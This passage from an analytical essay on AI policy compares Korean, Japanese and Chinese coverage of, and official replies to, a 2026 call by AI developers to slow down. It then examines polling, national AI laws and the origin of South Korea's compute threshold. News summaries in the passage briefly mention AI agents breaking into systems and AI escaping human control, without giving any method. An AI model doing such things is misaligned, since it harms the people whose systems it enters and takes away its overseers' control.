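Journalists' omissions probably mattered more than their choice of verb. TV Asahi's *「AIが制御できなくなる」開発者たちが踏み始めたブレーキ* (2026), a report from the Japanese broadcaster's New York bureau chief, covers self-improving AI, the agent break-ins and Coxon's fear of extinction. It omits the three-step plan and Amodei's wish to protect the American lead. Akahata's *ＡＩ開発　減速呼び掛け* (2026), in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, is much shorter but includes both. TV Asahi's readers would therefore have learned that Amodei was worried and wanted a slowdown, but not that he wanted one that kept America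 ahead.

### Nine responses in three languages

The table compares nine responses on the same five features. The sample is small and illustrative, so it can't show what is typical of any country's press. It also leaves out French, German, Spanish and Italian coverage, so it can't show how the call was received in the EU.

*"왜 하필 지금?"···앞서 달리는 AI 빅4의 수상한 '속도조절론'* (이, 2026) appeared on the Korean business site Newsway. iNews24's *美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'…韓 "영향 제한적, 기회·장벽 공존"* (2026) collected reactions from Korean companies and academics. *｢AIが私たちを滅ぼす｣著名研究者の警告から始まった『AI開発減速論』の現在地* (2026) appeared on the website of the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai. The rows for 이, Toyo Keizai and Beijing Daily are based on the headline and opening, which is as far as many readers get. A dash means that nothing under that heading appears in the headline and opening, or in the statement.

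| Response | Headline or key line, in English | Harm named | Who is responsible | Remedy | National competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea: 이, 14 September | "Why now, of all times?" The suspicious "speed adjustment" of AI's leading four | Abilities outrunning safeguards | Leading companies, perhaps protecting their position | Safeguards and control first | Only rivalry between companies |
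| Korea: iNews24, 14 September | "Limited impact" on Korea, "opportunity and barrier coexist" | AI escaping control | Developers who put performance before testing | Better testing | Yes: catching up, selling chips |
| Korea: National AI Strategy Committee, 1 October | "No AI speed adjustment" | Increased danger, not specified | – | Korean frontier models, with faster testing and control | Yes: a place in the top three |
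| Japan: TV Asahi, 15 September | "AI will become uncontrollable": the brake its developers have begun to press | Loss of control, extinction | Competing companies and countries | Brake now and cooperate | Yes, but America's against China |
| Japan: Akahata, 15 September | Call to slow AI development; beyond human control | Loss of control, takeover of the internet | The industry, not one company | Amodei's three steps | Yes, but that of America and its allies |
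| Japan: Toyo Keizai, 6 October | "AI will destroy us": where the slowdown debate stands | Extinction | – | A balance of safety and competition | As geopolitics |
| China: Beijing Daily, 13 September | Aimed at Chinese AI! America's "tech right" serves up a cold war script | Loss of control, as Amodei's stated reason | Americans in the technology industry | – | Yes: a plan aimed at China |
| China: 观察者网, 14 September | "Brake or no brake", China gets dragged in | Loss of control, cyberattacks | American companies and politicians | America should face the risks | Yes: America's wish to stay ahead |
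| China: foreign ministry, 15 September | China has "noted" the remarks from the American industry | Loss of control, misuse | – | Better rules at home, governance through the UN | Only as "development", weighed equally with safety |

All nine responses acknowledge some danger from AI, and most name loss of control or extinction. Existential risk was a much smaller category in studies of coverage up to 2024, though articles about a warning will naturally contain the warning. The responses differ much more over who is to blame and what should happen next.

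Korean coverage quickly turned to what a slowdown would mean for Korea. Two days after the essay, 정 (2026), in *[이슈플러스] AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*, called "safe acceleration" Korea's solution. But other Korean headlines expressed alarm. One warned that humanity would be in danger if things went on like this (진 (2026), in *이대로 가면 인류 위험"…앤트로픽 제안에 오픈AI·xAI·구글도 AI 개발 속도 조절 선언*).

The Japanese items describe a race between the United States and China and hardly mention Japan as a competitor. TV Asahi even ended by supporting a slowdown to gain time. This is surprising given how much Japan's government worries about falling behind, but the choice of outlets may explain it. A New York correspondent and a Communist newspaper have less reason to ask about Japanese industry than iNews24, which quoted people from Korean AI companies, has to ask about Korean industry.

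Japan came closest to an official position later, when the working group on the AI Promotion Act declined to regulate AI development itself. That seems to rule out a legal limit on the pace of development.

### Korea's answer on 1 October

South Korea's presidential National AI Strategy Committee responded to the warnings of 12 September by holding a seminar in Seoul on 1 October about the "speed adjustment argument". The committee rejected a slowdown, and the Electronic Times headlined its report "No AI speed adjustment" (*국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*, 2026). Korea would build its own frontier models and speed up its work on testing, control and security even more.

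The committee's Ha Jung-woo accepted that progress in AI had made it more dangerous, but he thought it more important to find a way for Korea to become a leading country with powerful AI of its own. He said Korea needed "safe frontier AI capability" to join the top three and become an irreplaceable part of the world's AI supply chain.

iNews24's *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"* (2026) reports that Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the Korean AI developer Upstage, feared that a slowdown in Korea would make the country's gap with the global technology giants permanent and deepen its dependence on them. He wanted Korea to consider adjusting its speed in line with the rest of the world only after it had acquired AI capable of "self-evolution".

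Kim's order of steps is almost the reverse of Amodei's. Amodei was first frightened by AI that improves itself, and wrote that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Kim would have Korea start thinking about restraint when AI reaches that point. His company, Upstage, also has an obvious interest, since it was one of the five teams the science ministry chose in 2025 to build national models.

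The worry about dependence is still serious. Washington had cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models that June, which gave Koreans fresh evidence of the risk of relying on American AI. But Amodei had asked frontier companies to slow down together, not Korea to slow down alone, and Korean models were not yet at the frontier. His first step, letting outsiders inspect a company's work, would not have required anyone in Korea to slow down either.

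Two other speakers came closer to his concerns. Lee Han-ul of the security company AIM Intelligence wanted Korea to be able to assess and control models independently, while also working with other countries. Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, argued that neither the AI Basic Act's high-impact category nor its duties for models above a compute threshold could adequately manage the risks of frontier AI. He said frontier models were becoming more general and less predictable too quickly for these rules.

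Choi's criticism is well founded, because a general-purpose agent can do harm outside the ten listed areas, and its behavior is hard to predict from the amount of computation used to train it. But a better category would not by itself slow AI development, so the committee could take Choi's advice and still reject Amodei's. Five weeks later, the committee created a task force on superintelligence without changing its position on speed.

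The Koreans iNews24 quoted in September were less anxious. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University expected little effect on Korean models because they were not yet powerful enough to cause such concern. Lee also thought a slowdown at the frontier might help Korea catch up. But an unnamed developer saw a risk that safety standards designed around the leading laboratories could become the world's standards and keep latecomers out.

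They also disagreed about chips. Lee thought weaker competition might reduce demand for data centres and therefore for the memory chips Korea sells. His colleague Choi Byung-ho replied that safety research also needs a great deal of computing power, so demand might even rise. Lee Jeong-su, who runs the language data company Flitto, probably understood the essay best. He thought it aimed to gain time to test models rather than stop research, and he agreed that testing had fallen far behind.

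### China's two answers

China's foreign ministry responded twice in two days, and 观察者网's *事关AI风险，中方再回应：注意到美国业界人士的言论* (2026) reports both replies. On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked its spokesman Guo Jiakun about the call to slow down and about Amodei's view that Chinese leadership in AI would endanger American security. Guo said that spreading "all kinds of threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He did not say whether AI should slow down.

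The state news agency's headline made Guo's answer sound like a dismissal of AI risk. He had been answering a question that was partly about China as a threat, and he spoke of "all kinds of threat narratives". In 新华社's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (2026), this became "AI threat narratives". Someone who read only the headline could easily conclude that Beijing considered warnings about AI harmful in themselves. Both texts are in Chinese, so the change did not come from translation.

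The next day Bloomberg asked for more detail, including on biological weapons. Guo again took no position on speed, but said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly countries had to improve their measures against loss of control. He mentioned the safety framework that China had published the day before. He also said that a few countries or companies could not produce an effective solution alone, and that the UN should be the main channel. This was a polite rejection of a plan that starts with American companies and their democratic allies.

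Chinese commentators who called the plan hostile could point to the essay's clauses about China, which 观察者网 described at length and fairly specifically. The site also included a foreign ministry statement criticizing American hype about China, but the ministry had issued it on 11 September, the day before the essay appeared.

Some Chinese criticism was about Amodei rather than China. DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* (2026) borrows a story from the novelist Jin Yong, in which martial artists kill each other over a secret manual until the master Wang Chongyang wins it and locks it away. The column treats the fear of AI as well founded, but argues that Wang could settle the matter because everyone accepted him as an arbiter and he made no money from the manual, whereas Amodei sells AI. Karpf made much the same objection in English a day later.

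### Did governments misunderstand the warning?

Officials did not talk as if there were little danger, so it is unlikely that they refused because a translation made it sound smaller. Ha said that the danger had grown, and Guo called for better measures against loss of control. The Korean committee also rejected the mildest version on offer, an "adjustment" of speed.

Korea and China gave reasons that concerned their position relative to the leaders in AI. A country that is behind gains if the leaders slow down and it doesn't, so Korea had good reason to welcome a slowdown in California and refuse one in Seoul. For China, the plan came with tighter chip controls and an explicit aim of keeping it behind, which different wording would not have made attractive. Only the Korean refusal was on industrial grounds, while the Chinese one was at least as much about who gets to set the rules.

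The United States is a useful check on the effect of translation, because Amodei's essay and Trump's refusal were both in English. Trump's stated reason, staying ahead of China, was also about his country's position.

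## Do public fears predict AI policy, or do governments copy each other?

Trump refused to slow AI down although Americans are among the most worried about it. If public fear drove AI law, the most worried countries would have the strictest laws, or at least be moving towards them. Comparing polls with laws gives a rough test. The main rival explanation is that officials copy foreign laws, in which case their own public's fears matter much less.

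### Do worried countries have stricter laws?

In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 5,023 Americans, surveyed in June, and 28,333 adults elsewhere, interviewed between January and April. Pew did not survey China.

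In the median country, 34 percent of people were mainly concerned about AI and 16 percent were mainly excited. The table also shows whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively.

| Country | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Both equally | Trust own country to regulate AI | Largest fine in a general AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 61% | 55% | 30 million won, suspended until at least 2027 |
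| Japan | 28% | 16% | 55% | 41% | None in the 2025 Act |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 53% | 70% | 7% of worldwide turnover, under the EU Act |
| France | 35% | 15% | 49% | 47% | The same |
| Spain | 39% | 19% | 38% | 55% | The same |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 37% | 37% | The same |
| United States | 50% | 10% | 38% | 44% | No general federal law |

Countries with more public concern about AI don't consistently have stricter AI laws. South Koreans were the least concerned of the 25 publics surveyed, yet South Korea has a binding AI law. Japan, where people were more concerned, has an AI law without penalties. Italy and the United States were tied as the most concerned. Italy applies the EU AI Act and has its own national law, whereas the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had given no agency broad powers over AI. In Australia, 49 percent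 were mainly concerned, and the government plans its first AI law for 2027.

Concern also varies widely among countries under the same law. In the nine EU members surveyed, it ranges from 29 percent in Germany to 50 percent in Italy. Yet in November 2023 the German and Italian governments both opposed strict rules for the most powerful models.

The EU and South Korea had passed their laws before Pew asked its question, so strict laws might have reassured people and lowered the concern Pew measured. This probably doesn't explain South Korea's 16 percent, since the Act was only weeks old and wouldn't take effect for another year. Japan is the better test, because Pew finished its interviews there a month before the Diet voted. The government's own advisers had cited strong public support for regulation, but the Diet still passed a law without penalties.

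General worry may also be a poor measure of what people want from a law. Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, deepfakes or jobs, so an Italian who fears for her job and an American who fears a machine takeover give the same answer. People who distrust their government may worry about AI but not want the government to have more power. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally trust their country more to regulate it.

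### What "more concerned" means in Korean

Small differences between countries in such a poll mean little, because they may come from the translation. A translator has to choose between *geokjeong*, an everyday Korean word for worry, and the more formal *uryeo*, or in Japanese between *shinpai* and *kenen*. Fewer people will probably choose an answer that uses a stronger word.

The middle answer, "equally", is a bigger problem. Survey researchers have often found that people in East Asia choose middle answers more than Americans do, and South Korea and Japan had the highest shares of "equally" in the survey. Among Japanese respondents who leaned one way or the other, 64 percent were concerned, almost the same as in Germany (63 percent) and Spain (67 percent). South Korea's figure rises to 42 percent on this measure but is still by far the lowest in the table. Only South Korea and Israel had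 more people who were mainly excited than mainly concerned, so South Korea's low level of concern is probably real.

Another Pew question gives more reason for caution. In Japan, 53 percent of people said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI, compared with 21 percent in South Korea and 6 percent of South Koreans aged 50 or over. Korean news portals cover AI heavily, so the gap may partly reflect what "a lot" means in each language, or how modest people are about what they know.

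Differences in interview method may also have exaggerated American worry relative to the other countries. Pew interviewed South Koreans, Japanese and the four European publics in the table by telephone, while most Americans answered online, and people tend to give a live interviewer more positive answers. The Ipsos AI Monitor instead asks people separately whether AI products make them nervous and whether they make them excited, so the same person can agree with both. This avoids the middle answer but introduces another bias, because people in some countries agree with statements more readily than people in others.

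South Koreans who had heard the most about AI were the most hopeful about it. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that 39 percent of those who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. This is the opposite of what we would expect if news coverage mostly frightened people. It doesn't show that news made them hopeful, since young people both hear more about AI and like it more.

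### Do stories about extinction distract people?

An experiment can separate the effect of a story from the kind of person who reads it. Hoes and Gilardi ran their three headline experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They took the headlines from real news and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines shown to each group would differ only in topic.

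In February, reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. It also raised their ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In June the first effect was 0.25 points and the second was 0.12, which was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

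In the one worrying result, from the May experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same adjustment, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. On its own, this result might reasonably suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In June, with more participants, the estimated difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

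Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were American and the rest British. To repeat the study in Korea, researchers would have to translate the headlines and also choose which newspaper to imitate, because the conservative Chosun Ilbo and the progressive Hankyoreh write about AI very differently. South Koreans also start out much less concerned, so they might react more strongly to the same headlines or dismiss them.

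The experiments also leave out institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts them as evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A ministry with ten lawyers has to choose between risks that a survey respondent can worry about at the same time. Japan's outline of November 2026 is not a clear example of this. Its binding duties leave out bias and copyright, but the AI Promotion Act had no binding rules on these either, and it dates from before officials became alarmed about models that can hack.

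Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction stories may fail to mobilise people because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and don't see their own lives in the story. If so, public pressure is unlikely to produce rules on catastrophic risk. South Korea has such rules even though its public is the least worried in Pew's survey.

### Where did 10²⁶ come from?

Policy diffusion is political scientists' term for the spread of a rule from one government to another, which can happen through copying, learning or pressure. The best-known version is the "Brussels effect", the influence of EU rules beyond the EU. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a *de facto* effect, when foreign companies follow EU rules voluntarily, from a *de jure* effect, when foreign governments adopt similar rules. Only the *de jure* effect would appear in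 the text of a foreign law.

South Korea's compute threshold is a good case for tracing whether governments copy each other. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that December EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵. The Korean draft of February 2023, which predated both, contained no duty based on computation. The Act of December 2024 included one, with the number left to a decree. The science ministry's announcement of the Act mentioned both the American order and the EU law.

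South Korea's threshold seems to come from Biden's order by way of a California law. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites "the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard" among the foreign trends it considered. The draft dates from November 2025, ten months after Trump revoked the order. The accompanying footnote cites the EU's law, which has a threshold of 10²⁵, and California's Frontier AI Transparency Act, which has one of 10²⁶. California probably took its figure from the order, since its legislators were already using it in a 2024 bill.

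The Korean ministry adopted the looser of the European and Californian standards, though Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* describes the Korean standard as a synthesis of the two. Mistral Large 2 is probably above the EU's threshold but would be well below South Korea's.

Evidence of borrowing is rarely this direct. We don't need domestic media coverage to explain the clause, and it would be a poor explanation anyway, because Korean coverage of generative AI in 2023 and 2024 was mostly about companies, chips and stocks. But a ministry can also cite a foreign law to defend a choice it made for other reasons, such as limiting the burden on Korean developers.

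### The European list

The evidence that South Korea took its list of sensitive uses from the EU is less direct, though still strong. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* dates the plan for a general law to July 2020, before the European Commission's proposal of April 2021. But the "high-risk" category in the Korean draft of February 2023 came after that proposal and used the Commission's term.

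Critics on both sides compared that draft with the EU's approach. According to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), advocates of innovation complained that the draft replicated the European approach and ignored the Korean technology industry's ability to survive through innovation. In July 2023 the national human rights commission asked for a bill closer to the EU's, with stronger remedies for individuals, more areas classed as high-risk, human rights impact assessments and orders to suspend dangerous systems.

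Two governments could independently single out AI used in hiring, lending and medical devices, because a wrong decision there can ruin someone's life, but they are less likely to independently choose much the same duties for it, such as risk management, record-keeping and human supervision. MLex's *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, written when the Act took effect in January 2026, described it as "inspired partly by the EU AI Act".

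Borrowing also weakens the polling comparison as a test of whether public worry leads to law. The comparison covers 25 countries, but nine of them share the EU Act and South Korea's law is partly modelled on it, so the number of independent cases is much smaller.

### What South Korea left out

Defenders of the domestic explanation reply that foreign laws only supply the options, and that debate at home decides which clauses a country adopts and how firmly it enforces them. What South Korea left out supports this view. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares the EU's four levels of risk with a simpler Korean scheme that has no prohibited category. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, describes small fines paired with tax breaks and research funds for national AI champions. The Act includes the impact assessment that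 the human rights commission wanted, but companies only have to make an effort to carry one out.

Japan is even stronger evidence for this reply. Its officials could read the same American order and EU Act as Korean officials, but in 2025 they adopted neither a threshold nor a list. IGCC's *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (2026), from a University of California institute, calls the Korean framework "binding and horizontal" and the Japanese one "promotional and administrative". Since both governments had the same foreign rules available to copy, those rules can't explain the difference.

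Research on the EU AI Act's influence tends to support this. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* notes that South Korea and Japan both concentrated on innovation and avoided some of the Act's stricter requirements, but it doesn't settle how much influence the EU had. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, argues that the Brussels effect describes the Act's effect abroad less well than "experimentalist governance", in which governments share broad aims, try their own versions and revise them after comparing results. Japan's working group did much the same in 2026, when it studied foreign thresholds and fines after some companies had refused to cooperate under the country's voluntary law.

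In South Korea, civic groups and the human rights commission argued publicly for years for a law closer to the EU's, and mostly lost to a ministry that wanted the industry to grow. Official and commercial priorities seem to have shaped which foreign clauses the country adopted more than public fear did. Low public concern may still have made it easier to suspend the fines, but less concern doesn't always lead to a weaker law, since Japan's public was more worried than South Korea's and its law was weaker.

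### Why December 2024?

The parliamentary calendar, rather than public fear or copying, explains much of the delay in passing South Korea's AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, legislators had a comprehensive bill in 2021, and the approaching election of April 2024 raised concern that the Assembly would scrap it. The bill, by then merged with others, lapsed after the election, and the next Assembly passed a law with many of the same duties.

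The bargaining was about issues that hardly appear in the international debate on AI risk. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes the meeting of 17 December 2024, two weeks after President Yoon declared martial law. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected to the exemption for defence and national security, whose scope the government could set by decree. He pointed out that someone had tracked legislators' locations during the recent "insurrection", and asked whether AI could be used for the same purpose. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered that a separate law could deal with defence later. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party complained that the merged bill gave the ministry investigative powers that the original bills had lacked.

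An official from the culture ministry then asked for a requirement to disclose lists of training data, which would have helped copyright owners. Kim Hyun, also a Democrat, called this unacceptable. Yoo said that the acting president, Han Duck-soo, had settled the matter that morning and that the official had apparently not gone through the proper channels. So copyright owners lost a clause similar to one in the EU Act, for reasons that had nothing to do with newspapers or polls.

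Members agreed that the Act should pass quickly, and the promise of later laws made that easier. This speed led to problems afterwards. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, describes how the ministry "recalibrated" the Act through its rules once controversy grew and had to work around "legislative errors" in the transparency clause.

According to the newspaper's account, nobody at the committee meeting discussed the duties for very large models. Those duties cost Korean companies nothing for the time being, so neither party had much reason to bargain over them.
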